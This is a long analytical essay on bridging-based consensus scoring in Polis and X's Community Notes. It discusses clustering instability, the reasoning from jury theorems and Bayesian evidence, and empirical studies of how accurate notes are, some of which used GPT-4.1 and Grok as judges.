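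Such changes in the number of groups are fairly common. Gelauff collected 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. About three quarters of those with a recorded number of groups had two. Gelauff then reclustered the final votes in 112 conversations, keeping Polis's other settings, and got the same number of groups as Polis in only 70. The new number was higher in 33 and lower in 9. The numbers differ because Polis updates its previous map and groups when new votes arrive instead of starting from scratch. The result therefore depends partly on the order in which people voted, so nobody can reproduce it from the final votes alone.

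Gelauff claims only that the fresh groups are different, not that they are more accurate. But facilitators, journalists and researchers routinely report the number of groups as a fact about the public.

Blair and colleagues found the same problem when they checked their own version of the Polis score on a conversation with 371 statements. With Polis's groups, their scores matched the official ones almost exactly. With groups from their own k-means clustering, designed to match Polis's as closely as possible, one statement's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall order remained similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the grouping affects individual statements more than the broad ranking. That is still a problem for organizers who act on only the top few statements.

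Whether a different grouping is an error depends on what a group is supposed to be. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* allows several definitions. Organizers could define the groups by people's responses to a few hand-picked statements, in which case the organizers decide what the groups are. The term can also refer to hypothetical "real world" types of opinion that explain how people vote, and k-means could misidentify those.

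### Averaging over many divisions

Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions of the participants instead of looking for a single correct one. In their method, every statement divides the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. To score the late bus proposal, the method measures its approval among supporters and opponents of the car ban, does the same for each of the other proposals, and averages the results.

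Suppose the town also votes on closing a school in the south, and all 50 northerners approve while all 50 southerners object. The late bus has the support of 60 percent of Greens and 60 percent of Blues, but it mainly serves the north, where 48 of the 50 residents want it, compared with 12 of the 50 in the south. The car ban divides Greens from Blues, and the bus's lower approval rate between those two groups is 0.6. The school vote divides north from south, and the bus's lower rate there is 0.24. The bus scores the average of the two, 0.42, instead of the 0.6 it would get if the town were split only into Greens and Blues.

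The method still needs a formula for each division, and Blair and colleagues develop two main ones. *Pairwise disagreement* follows Polis in counting pairs. For every pair of people who approve of a statement, it finds the share of all statements on which the two voted differently, then adds up these shares. A statement scores well if many people approve of it and those people disagree on many other statements.

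The *p-mean*, like Remesh, uses approval rates. It takes a kind of average of the two rates, and the number *p* determines how much the lower one counts. With *p* = 1, the score is the ordinary approval rate, regardless of where the support comes from, so the late bus gets 0.6 on the school division. With *p* = −1, the bus gets 0.38. As *p* goes to minus infinity, the score approaches the lower rate, 0.24. Designers have to choose *p* themselves, which means deciding how much total support to give up for more even support.

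Blair and colleagues support the averaging method with a proof from three axioms, or conditions they think a good score should meet. The score should stay the same when voters' identities are swapped, and when every voter is replaced with the same number of copies. The third axiom, additivity, is that the score for a combined set of statements should be the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by their size. They prove that a score satisfies all three axioms exactly when it averages over the divisions created by each statement.

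The argument depends mostly on additivity, which is open to challenge. Additivity makes every statement count equally, so a division over a trivial matter has as much influence as one over an important matter, and ten near-identical statements have ten times the influence of one. Organizers would have considerable control over the average, since Gelauff found that they typically write 23 statements before voting starts. Blair and colleagues expect contentious issues to attract more statements and moderators to remove irrelevant ones. They also suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements, but someone would have to decide which statements those are.

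They also acknowledge that their method cannot tell a population with two hostile blocs from one with many crisscrossing disagreements. This is a drawback for anyone who cares about bridging mainly because of hostile blocs.

### Tests on French elections

Blair and colleagues compared the scores on surveys from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which voters marked every candidate they approved of. The 2007 data covers 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. The centrist François Bayrou had 47 percent approval, the highest of the five leading candidates they show, and came first on both pairwise disagreement and the p-mean. Polis's score ranked him 11th and Arlette Laguiller first, although fewer voters approved of her (43 percent) and her supporters were more alike in their other choices.

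This result shows how badly one unfortunate grouping can distort the score, but not how often that happens. On the 2002 data, Polis's score and the p-mean agreed on the winner, and Polis's score ranked Bayrou second. Elections also differ from the conversations the developers built Polis for. Small and colleagues say the method needs at least "tens of comments", and the 2007 election had only 12 candidates.

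Blair and colleagues then hid some of the votes and compared each method's new ranking with its own ranking on the complete votes, which they treated as correct. When they hid votes at random, Polis's ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes remained, while the other two methods' rankings stayed reliable.

The gap widened when they imitated the way Polis chooses which statement to show next. Polis's formula favors new statements and ones that people have agreed with. Gelauff calculates that a statement with ten agree votes gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagree votes. (A software bug gave all statements equal weight from March 2025 to July 2026.) With this selection and few votes, Polis's ranking was negatively correlated with its ranking on the full data, so it tended to reverse the order of the candidates. In the public collection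 of Polis datasets that Blair and colleagues consulted, the median dataset contains only 15.5 percent of the possible votes, well within the range where the ranking failed.

However, the experiment probably exaggerates the danger. Keeping 15 percent of the votes on 12 candidates leaves about two votes per person, whereas the median conversation in Gelauff's collection has 32.5 votes per participant. Blair and colleagues also kept Polis's rule of leaving out people with fewer than seven votes. When 85 percent of the votes are hidden at random, fewer than one voter in a thousand still has at least seven, so hardly anyone is left to group. A better test would hide votes in a conversation with about a hundred statements. Still, the regrouping results on real Polis data are a reason to doubt small differences in rank.

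### What the choice between formulas rests on

Blair and colleagues judge the formulas by their axioms, their stability, and how varied the supporters of the top-ranked items are. They do not test whether high-scoring statements are truer, fairer or more workable, but Wojcik and colleagues did check the Community Notes score against surveys.

Blair and colleagues' approach fits the definitional reading, on which the task is to find a good definition rather than predict some further quality. A definition can still be poor, and Bayrou's 11th place counts against Polis's formula because a centrist with wide support is the sort of candidate people have in mind when they talk about bridging.

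The stability tests do involve a right answer, the ranking that would result if everyone voted on everything. A score based on 15 percent of the votes is an estimate of that result and can be wrong. Someone who holds the definitional reading therefore has to say which votes define the consensus. If the complete set defines it, most Polis results are only estimates. If the votes actually cast define it, an unstable ranking is not mistaken, but it would be hard to explain to participants why a different order of arrival would have produced a different consensus.

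Designers have considerable discretion over the definition, and some of their choices depend on moral or political views. For example, suppose 30 people in each of two groups approve of a statement and 40 people do not. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, all 40 are in the larger group and Polis's product is 0.43. If the groups have 50 members each, there are 20 in each group and the product is 0.36. Polis's formula therefore gives a lower score when the opponents are split between the groups than when they are all in one. One could defend this by arguing that a statement with opponents in both groups has not won over either. But Blair and colleagues cite researchers who hold that a large, like-minded group of opponents should be able to veto a proposal. They see no decisive answer and choose pairwise disagreement, a formula that ignores which group the opponents belong to.

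Revel and Pénigaud take a position between the two readings. They argue that the collective will does not exist independently of the procedures that represent it, which sounds definitional. But they also call these representations fallible, because a good one must respond to real changes in what people want. They conclude that the results should guide a public's discussions without binding its decisions. That advice matters most where organizers act directly on the ranking, for instance to choose principles for an AI model.

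Researchers can also test a method by asking people how well its results represent them. Gelauff cites a randomized trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries of opinion from Polis and two other algorithms. People felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, than by the one from Polis.

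## When is agreement between opponents evidence that something is true or good?

Someone's approval of a note is evidence that the note is accurate only if she would have been less likely to approve it had it been inaccurate. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, traces this test to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who asked how much a second expert's agreement should add to a listener's trust in the first. It adds nothing if the second expert would have agreed whether or not the first was right. The same test explains why approval from opponents can be strong evidence but is sometimes hardly evidence at all.

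### Why the reluctant side matters most

Suppose a note makes the Greens in the imaginary town look good and, before anyone rates it, has a 50 percent chance of being accurate. Greens are glad to see it, so a Green rater approves it 90 percent of the time if it is accurate and 80 percent if it isn't. Blues look for faults, so a Blue rater approves it 60 percent of the time if it is accurate and 10 percent if it isn't.

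Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, each approval multiplies the odds that the note is accurate by the ratio of the two rates. That ratio is 90/80 = 1.125 for a Green approval and 60/10 = 6 for a Blue one. If the raters judge the note separately, the ratios multiply.

| Approvals | Odds that the note is accurate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
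| Two Greens | 1.27 to 1 | 56% |
| One Blue | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| One Green and one Blue | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |

Nearly all the evidence comes from the Blue rater, who had a reason to object. About 15 Green approvals would move the odds as far as one Blue approval does. The final probability also depends on the share of such notes that are accurate to begin with. If only one in ten were, approval from one Green and one Blue rater would raise the probability to just 43 percent.

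Agreement between raters from the same camp can also be strong evidence. Suppose a different note favors neither camp, and raters in both camps approve it 80 percent of the time if it is accurate and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. Two approvals then raise the probability that it is accurate to 88 percent, even if both come from Greens. The evidence is strong because neither rater had a motive to approve a bad note. Requiring approval from both camps is useful when some raters do have such a motive and the software can't identify them, because whichever camp a note favors, the other has to approve it too.

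A majority vote can pass an inaccurate note because it flatters the larger group. In a town of 60 Greens and 40 Blues, an inaccurate note that flatters the Greens would pass if it got 48 Green votes and 4 Blue ones. An inaccurate note that flatters the Blues equally would get 32 Blue votes and 6 Green ones, and fail. Scoring each note by the lower of the two groups' approval rates gives both notes 0.1.

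### Claims that flatter both sides

Now suppose a note claims that people in this town give more to charity than people in the next one. Greens and Blues both like to hear this, so raters in either camp approve the note 90 percent of the time if it is accurate and 80 percent of the time if it isn't. The note gets a high bridging score, but one approval from each camp raises the probability that it is accurate from 50 percent to only 56 percent, the same increase that two Green approvals produced for the earlier note.

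| Note | Green approval | Blue approval | Lower rate | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters Greens, accurate | 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Flatters Greens, inaccurate | 80% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Flatters both, accurate | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Flatters both, inaccurate | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The false note about charity scores higher than the accurate note about the Greens on both measures. Without its penalties, the Community Notes intercept equals the average of the two rates. The false note could pass even with the penalties, because four approvals out of five from each side were enough to put note D above X's cut-off.

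An observer who knew that the claim flattered both camps could distinguish 80 percent approval from 90 percent with a few hundred independent ratings. But a bridging score doesn't record whom a note flatters, and 80 percent approval from both camps would be an outstanding result for a note that flattered only one.

The score is still good evidence that both camps would accept the claim, which matters to people who value bridging because it persuades. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends bridging mainly for this reason, arguing that replies to misinformation need approval across groups to correct anyone's beliefs. This is a sound reason to want approval from people who would otherwise resist a true correction, but such approval doesn't protect against a false correction that everyone welcomes.

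The two examples show that agreement between opponents is evidence of quality only if three conditions hold. Raters in at least one camp must be less likely to approve a note when it is wrong. The two camps must not share errors. And the division that the software measures must be the one that biases people's judgment of the item.

The need for raters to respond to accuracy is easy to overlook because people can have firm opinions about a note they cannot check. If Blues approved 60 percent of accurate notes and 60 percent of inaccurate ones, perhaps because they were judging tone, a Blue approval would multiply the odds that a note is accurate by one, leaving them unchanged. Blues would still look like demanding critics because they would reject four notes in ten.

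### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

The classic argument that agreement is evidence of truth is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member has the same chance, above one half, of being right. If their votes are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

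Voters are rarely independent in the sense the theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but the votes can still have common causes, such as the same witness or the same newspaper. Political camps make votes even less independent. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* proves results like Condorcet's for legislators, assuming each votes on her own best judgment and not in alliance with a faction.

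In the example, ten independent Green approvals would raise the probability that the note is accurate to 76 percent. If all ten Greens follow one Green commentator, their approvals provide no more evidence than his alone, and the probability is 53 percent. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on jury theorems, not ranking, describes such an "opinion leader" as a standard way to model dependence, and warns that correlated errors and systematic biases can erode or even reverse the majority's advantage. The advantage reverses for inaccurate notes that flatter Greens. Greens approve 80 percent of these notes, so the more Greens vote on one, the more likely a Green majority is to get it wrong.

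Bridging is a partial remedy because it gives less weight to the size of a camp and brings together people whose errors tend to run in opposite directions. Across notes that flatter the Greens, half of them accurate, two Green raters are both right 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if their votes were unrelated, because they tend to err together. A Green and a Blue are both right 36 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent if their votes were unrelated, because the Blue is more likely to be right when the Green is wrong.

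Negatively correlated errors can make a group much more reliable than its members. If three jurors are each right two thirds of the time and vote independently, their majority is right 74 percent of the time. If their errors never overlap, so that exactly two of them are right on every case, the majority is always right. *More, better or different?* (2024) asks whether choosing jurors with different basic moral outlooks could make their errors overlap less, which is similar to the idea behind bridging.

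Choosing raters with opposed outlooks doesn't help when something misleads all of them. Suppose that one in ten inaccurate notes rests on a forgery so convincing that both camps rate the note as they would an accurate one. If the raters' errors were independent, five approvals from each camp would raise the probability that a note is accurate above 99.9 percent. With these forgeries, the probability can't exceed 91 percent however many people approve, because notes based on them get the same ratings as accurate notes.

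Dietrich and List (2026) prove a more general version of this limit in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Condorcet assumed that voters are always more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and List assume only that voters *tend* to be, which allows for situations that mislead most people. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability typically levels off below certainty, because adding raters reduces the effect of individual mistakes but can't correct for misleading evidence that everyone shares.

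Condorcet's stronger conclusion is also hard to defend by describing the situation in more detail. If an analyst takes the forgery into account, the raters' remaining errors may well be independent, but nearly all the raters are likely to be wrong in that situation. If she leaves the forgery out, the raters look competent on average, but their errors are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that the two assumptions are almost never justified together.

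### When knowledge explains a consensus

Calculating a probability requires approval rates that may be unknown. Miller suggests judging agreement without them, by asking whether shared knowledge best explains it. The alternatives are that people were lucky, that something misled them all, or that they agreed for reasons unrelated to truth. In 1956, for example, American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that concealed serious disagreements about safe levels. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and that the public would not cope with uncertainty. Bridging guards fairly well against this sort of agreement, since raters who vote separately have no joint reputation to protect.

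Miller discusses an argument by the philosopher Aviezer Tucker that closely resembles the usual case for bridging. Tucker holds that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus if its members are numerous and uncoerced, and no interest or bias common to a subgroup could explain why they agree. Bias could explain the consensus only if each subgroup's own bias pushed it toward the same view. Tucker multiplies the probabilities that each would do so and concludes that this coincidence is unlikely.

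Miller replies that different biases often lead to the same falsehood. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An eminent scientist had published an influential paper that seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Standard physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies held patents on antacids, which patients took continuously, and had little interest in a disease that a single course of antibiotics could cure. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering their role in ulcers.

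Tucker's multiplication is even less reassuring with two camps than with many. For the note about charity, the probability that one rater from each camp approves is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the note is inaccurate and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it is accurate, so their agreement only slightly favors accuracy. With ten camps equally prone to approve the claim, one approval from each would raise the probability of accuracy to 76 percent, compared with 56 percent for two.

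Miller concludes that a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge if it meets three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree. The people who agree should share standards of evidence and understand their claim in the same way. Varied lines of evidence should all seem to support the claim. The people who agree should also be socially diverse.

Bridging is designed to secure diversity, but only along the division it measures. It does little to ensure that the camps share standards of evidence or mean the same thing by what they endorse. Greens and Blues who trust different newspapers may not share standards of evidence, and the more opposed the camps are, the less likely they are to do so. If they endorse the same sentence but mean different things by it, their votes don't support any single claim. Miller cites a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo where, on one account,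 delegates could agree because terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" were open to several interpretations.

Varied evidence may be even harder to get from ratings. A thousand people who read the same note and follow the same link have seen one source. Their agreement shows that the source convinces people with different politics, which is useful to know, but they haven't each investigated the claim separately. A note that cites court records, a photograph and an official statistic would be better supported than a note with the same score that cites only one newspaper article.

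### Does the software measure the right division?

Miller imagines scientists agreeing, on the basis of varied studies, that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Then it emerges that tobacco companies helped fund every study. Learning that the researchers came from many countries and political parties would not restore confidence in them, because the bias comes from money. Their agreement would be more convincing if some of them had no financial ties to the industry.

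Community Notes divides raters along what Konya and colleagues call the "most salient dimension of disagreement", whatever the note is about. A left-wing rater and a right-wing rater therefore count as opponents even if they both distrust public health agencies. If a note appeals to that distrust, the two are on the same side, and approval from both could be worth no more than approval from two Greens. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second viewpoint line in ratings on COVID-19, which gives this concern some empirical support.

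Baxter's remark that the method almost works better on polarizing subjects needs the same qualification. Polarization helps if it gives one camp a reason to look for faults in the note. But even on a polarizing subject, a particular claim can suit both camps, such as the claim that a third party is to blame.

Miller's case for diversity also covers biases nobody has thought of. He compares diversity with a randomized medical trial, which balances unknown differences between patients as well as known ones. Diversity of many kinds might do the same for a group of raters. Placing raters on a single viewpoint line is more like matching patients by age alone, which controls for age and whatever is correlated with it. Blair and colleagues' method averages over many divisions, so it comes closer to Miller's ideal, but it can still find only divisions that appear in the votes.

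### From facts to norms

The statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907 that about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox at an English fair. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List use this example to introduce judgments that track the truth, and their theorems assume that there is an independent fact to track. A note about vaccine doses meets this assumption, but a Polis statement that the town *should* tax second homes may not, because no measurement will settle it.

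The political philosopher Joshua Cohen set out three requirements for votes on such questions to be evidence in his 1986 essay "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy" (quoted in Schwartzberg 2015, *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*). There must be an independent standard of correct decisions. Votes must express beliefs about what that standard requires, not personal preferences. And people must adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

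Cohen defines such a standard as a view of what is just or good for everyone that is "independent of current consensus and the outcomes of votes". Agreement between Greens and Blues therefore can't define the standard, since that agreement is itself a current consensus. Cohen took his own standard from Rawls's principles of justice, which include equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. If the whole town voted to ban a small religious sect, the decision would violate equal liberty and be wrong despite the agreement.

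If there is such a standard, the reasoning about reluctant approvers applies to norms as well. Suppose the town proposes a tax that falls mainly on Blue shopkeepers. Approval from Blues is good evidence that the tax is fair, because they would pay it, while approval from Greens shows little. Suppose instead that the town proposes to save money by releasing its sewage upstream of a village, whose residents have no vote. Greens and Blues both gain, so approval from both camps is weak evidence of fairness, for the same reason as in the charitable giving example.

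Cohen's requirement that votes express beliefs is harder to meet on Polis than on Community Notes. Rousseau, on whom Cohen drew, held that a citizen who loses a vote about the common good should conclude that she was mistaken about it. But suppose a Polis participant opposes later buses because she lives beside the bus stop and they would disturb her sleep. Learning that both camps want the buses gives her no reason to think she was mistaken. Her vote could still be useful as evidence of what serves her interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems in which each person votes only on what serves her own interests and the group still tends to choose what serves the common interest. People usually know whether a later bus would help them, so support in both camps is good evidence that the buses would benefit many people in each.

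Whether approval tracks *justice* is much harder to check. A researcher can check notes against primary sources and estimate how often Blues approve inaccurate ones. To estimate how often they approve unjust policies, she would first need to know which policies are unjust, and that is usually what people are arguing about. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, compares the problem with testing the first thermometers. Chemists couldn't tell whether a thermometer was accurate without knowing the temperature of the water, which they needed an accurate thermometer to measure.

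One option is to test a procedure on a related question that has a clearer answer. Williams discusses a study by William Berger and Adam Sales, who found evidence that American voters usually choose the presidential candidate who is better for economic growth. He objects that the better candidate for growth need not be the more just one, so voters' skill at choosing the first doesn't prove that they can choose the second. The same objection would apply to using the accuracy of Community Notes to show that the statements Polis ranks highly are fair.

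The philosopher David Estlund suggests testing political procedures on disasters that everyone should want to avoid, such as famine and genocide. A procedure that reliably avoids them would deserve some trust on other matters. Williams replies that people dispute which events belong on the list, and that a thermometer can be right at boiling point and wrong everywhere else. These are good reasons not to assign precise probabilities to norms, but approval from the people a policy burdens may still be evidence. We can have reason to think that people resist unfair burdens without being able to measure how often they do.

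### When acceptance is the standard

A defender of bridging may reply that the only standard for some norms is whether all sides can accept them. Suppose the Greens and Blues need someone to chair their debates. A good chair is largely one whom both groups trust. Similarly, a rule for sharing a park or taking turns to speak is good in large part because the people who must live with it accept it.

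Williams denies that one can make a procedure accurate "by fiat", by defining the right answer as whatever the procedure produces. This objection is persuasive for temperature, because scientists later found better thermometers, and no thermometer could have been better than the first if the first had been right by definition. The objection is equally strong against someone who defines *justice* as whatever scores well on Polis. It is weaker for the chair, because the camps' trust is not a measure of something else.

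But "acceptable to both camps" can mean either that both camps did approve or that both would approve if they understood what they were accepting. In the first sense, the votes settle whether something is acceptable and aren't evidence of anything further. The second sense is different because voters can be mistaken. If both camps voted for a chair and then learned that a property developer had been paying her, they would say that they had made a mistake and that she was never acceptable. In this sense, acceptability doesn't depend on the votes, so the votes can be wrong and bridging is once again an imperfect procedure.

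The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems points out that the theorems don't need moral facts that exist apart from human beings. They can use a standard that a society has constructed, provided it existed before the group decided. What both camps would accept on reflection could qualify, but the vote tally could not, because the vote creates it.

The reply also depends on who "all sides" are. Greens and Blues can settle between themselves who chairs their debates, but the sewage dispute also involves the villagers downstream, who don't appear in the data. If a policy should be acceptable to everyone it affects, a high score from two camps is only partial evidence that it is. The score is better evidence for a rule that binds only the people who voted.

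Schwartzberg prefers to give up the independent standard while still treating votes as judgments. She calls this view "judgment democracy". It appeals because it respects citizens' capacity to judge without requiring proof that the majority is usually right. She reports that Cohen himself, while writing his essay, had begun to doubt that democracy was fundamentally about pooling opinions on such a standard. One could defend Polis in the same way, as a means of taking everyone's judgment seriously. That would be a reason to listen to what both camps approve, but it would not make their agreement evidence that they are right.

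Acceptance is also limited as a standard for what a group should do, because most people in each camp can accept each of several statements that conflict when taken together. Suppose two thirds of each camp accept each of three statements: the town should halve its carbon emissions, it can do so only by closing its gas plant, and the plant should stay open. Every voter can still be consistent if a different third of each camp rejects each statement. All three statements would get the same bridging score, but the town can't act on all of them.

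Dietrich and List show that the same thing happens when experts vote on linked predictions about the climate, where at least one of the collective judgments must be false. If acceptance is the only standard for what the town should do, none of the three statements about the gas plant is a mistake, but the town cannot use them together as guidance. As one remedy, Dietrich and List consider voting on some statements as premises and deriving the rest. If the town takes the first two statements as its premises, it has to close the plant, but if it takes the last two, it has to give up on halving its emissions.

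## Do notes that pass the bridging test turn out to be accurate?

To find out whether agreement between opposed groups indicates accuracy, as Baxter believes, researchers have to check notes against something other than the ratings, and they have to include notes that raters turned down. If 97 percent of displayed notes were accurate, readers could trust them. But if 97 percent of rejected notes were accurate too, the accuracy would be due to the people who write notes, not to bridging. Few studies make both checks.

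### What the Birdwatch surveys measured

In 2021 and 2022, Wojcik and colleagues tested notes from the Birdwatch pilot on Twitter users who were not taking part in it. Some respondents saw a post alone and others saw it with a contributor's note underneath. The team asked both groups whether they agreed with a summary of the post's main claim. A third group saw the post and the note and rated how helpful the note was.

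The December 2021 wave had 7,387 respondents and used 38 notes. People who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41 percent less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84 percent supermajority rule, the reduction was 22 percent. Respondents also found the matrix factorization notes more helpful than the supermajority notes, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. The estimate for Republicans has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the real gain could be zero.

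There are two reasons to doubt that the gap between 41 and 22 percent measures the advantage of bridging. First, the team used this wave to choose among several candidate algorithms. The best performer in such a comparison often owes part of its lead to luck, so the lead tends to shrink in later tests.

The other is that the two rules picked notes on different posts. The team's unweighted regression results imply the following levels of agreement.

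| Rule that chose the notes | Agreed with the post, no note shown | Agreed with the post, note shown |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 32% | 21% |
| Supermajority | 23% | 20% |

People believed the two sets of posts about equally often once notes were attached. The matrix factorization notes reduced belief more because more people believed those posts to begin with. Finding posts that people believe but will stop believing after reading a note is useful, but it is not the same as finding better notes. The comparison also rests on few notes. Matrix factorization accounts for about a quarter of the responses, which suggests it chose roughly nine notes, and the supermajority rule chose some of those too. A fairer test would have each rule choose between competing notes on the same post.

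The team had already settled on its algorithm before the April 2022 wave, which had 15,935 respondents and 46 notes, so this wave avoided the problem of picking a winner. Notes reduced agreement with the posts by 26 percent, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. This is good evidence that high-scoring notes persuade people in both parties. However, the wave had no supermajority group, so it does not show that bridging persuades better than a simple count. Some notes scored as low as 0.3, below the 0.40 needed for display, which may partly explain why the effect was smaller than in December. The notes were rated helpful by 64 percent of respondents (78 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans).

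Wojcik and colleagues did not test whether the notes were true in either wave. They called a note informative if it moved readers away from the post's claim, so a persuasive note that wrongly "corrected" a true post would have counted as a success. The same limitation applies to a later experiment on Twitter itself, which found that people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts.

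The results also depended heavily on which question people were asked. In April, people who saw a note were less likely to agree with the post's claim but no less likely to call the post accurate. The team suspects that some readers accepted that the specific claim was wrong but still felt that the post expressed a larger truth.

The surveys contain one small check of accuracy. To avoid misinforming respondents, the team removed notes with factual errors on matters of broad public interest before the survey began. In April it removed three of the 49 high-scoring notes that were otherwise suitable, or about 6 percent. This suggests that most of them were accurate, although the team did not report how many low-scoring notes would have failed the same check.

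### What medical reviewers found

The best-known direct check of accuracy appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, the researchers found 657 notes about COVID-19 vaccination from the year to December 12, 2023. Evaluators working with an infectious disease physician and a virologist judged a random sample of 205. They rated 97.5 percent entirely accurate, 2 percent partially accurate and 0.5 percent, or one note, inaccurate. Almost half of the sampled notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7 percent relied on weak ones such as blogs and tabloids.

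CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, a report from an infectious disease news service, adds that the reviewers agreed about accuracy on 96 percent of notes before they resolved their differences. This does not show that they could reliably spot an inaccurate note, because two reviewers who each picked 97.5 percent of notes at random and called them accurate would agree about 95 percent of the time. The reviewers' expertise is, however, a reason to think they could.

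The study is strong evidence that notes on this subject were rarely wrong, but much weaker evidence about bridging, because neither account reports a comparison with rejected notes. The value of the score depends on how accurate those rejected notes were. For notes that passed, 97.5 percent accuracy means odds of 39 to 1 that a note is accurate. If 95 percent of rejected vaccine notes were also accurate, their odds would be 19 to 1, and notes that passed would have only about twice those odds. If 60 percent were accurate, their odds would be 1.5 to 1, and notes that passed would have 26 times those odds.

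The subject may also have been easy to fact-check. Nimit Desai, one of the researchers, said that the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation". A contributor correcting a false claim about vaccines can often link to a trial or a health agency. Claims about a politician's motives or the first hours of a war are harder to check, so notes on those subjects might contain more errors.

### Comparing accepted notes with rejected ones

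*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared 634 English-language health notes that Community Notes had rated "Helpful" with 634 rated "Not Helpful". The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to judge whether each note's sources were relevant and whether the note represented them correctly. Seventy-five percent of the helpful notes met both criteria, compared with 44 percent of the unhelpful ones.

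In the whole sample, 60 percent of notes passed the check for soundness, compared with 75 percent of those raters accepted and 44 percent of those they rejected. The raters' decision is therefore informative about whether a note is sound, but far from conclusive. Irrelevant links do not fully explain the difference. Among notes with relevant sources, the model judged 84 percent of those rated helpful correct, compared with 62 percent of those rated unhelpful.

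The 75 percent doesn't contradict the 97.5 percent in the vaccine study, because the two teams tested different things. The medical reviewers checked whether a note was accurate, while Wu and colleagues checked whether it represented its sources faithfully, without errors, exaggeration or selective framing. A note can fail the second test and still be true. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90 percent of vaccinated people. Raters approved a note whose link led to general information about heart disease and did not mention COVID-19 vaccines. A note rejecting the post's claim could well be right even if its link doesn't support it. Conversely, a note that faithfully summarized a bad study could pass the second test and be wrong.

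In Wu and colleagues' study, two experts examined 89 helpful notes that the model had classified as relevant but incorrect. They attributed the failures to claims that the sources didn't support, misread sources and overgeneralization. This evidence supports the conclusion that raters often miss poor sourcing. Wu and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigor, but the experts' categories don't explain why raters liked the notes. Raters may not have opened the links.

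A larger problem is that the comparison leaves out the notes on which bridging matters most. About 88 percent of the health notes that Wu and colleagues collected stayed at "Needs More Ratings". Notes that divide the two camps tend to end up there, along with notes that few people rated and accurate notes that X never showed. A "Not Helpful" note is usually one that raters on both sides disliked, so almost any way of counting votes would separate it from a note that both sides liked.

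In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) included undecided notes. They collected posts from January and February 2026 under which an X user had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, whether the post was true. For the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, they checked whether any notes called the post misleading and whether X displayed one.

| | Posts Grok judged false | Posts Grok judged true |
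|---|---|---|
| Had a note calling the post misleading | 25.4% | 10.0% |
| Had such a note displayed, if one existed | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| Median number of ratings for these notes | 45 | 79 |
| Share of these notes' ratings that were "helpful" | 54.7% | 47.8% |

The top row reflects which posts note writers chose to challenge, and they were already more likely to challenge false ones. The row below it reflects what raters and the scoring system added. Grok had judged about 29 percent of all posts with a critical note to be true, compared with about 19 percent of those where X displayed such a note. The rating process therefore removed some mistaken corrections, but far from all. The odds that a post was false were about 1.8 times as high when a critical note was displayed as they were across all posts with one, compared with a factor of 6 for a single approval from a Blue rater in the earlier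 invented example.

Those 19 percent are not all errors. More than a third of the displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true addressed framing, missing context, outdated information or side details, and did not dispute the main claim. Grok also makes mistakes. When Wack and Warren checked a sample of the posts with Perplexity, another AI service, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones, excluding posts it could not resolve. If Grok's mistakes are unrelated to how people rate notes, they make the rating process look worse at distinguishing true posts from false ones than it is.

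However, Grok and the raters may not have judged the posts independently. Grok could seldom have copied a displayed note, because only 6 percent of them were visible before the first question to Grok. But Grok usually answered within about a minute, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after that first question, so contributors had time to read Grok's verdict before they wrote or rated a note. If many did, some of the match between Grok and Community Notes is due to Grok's influence on the contributors.

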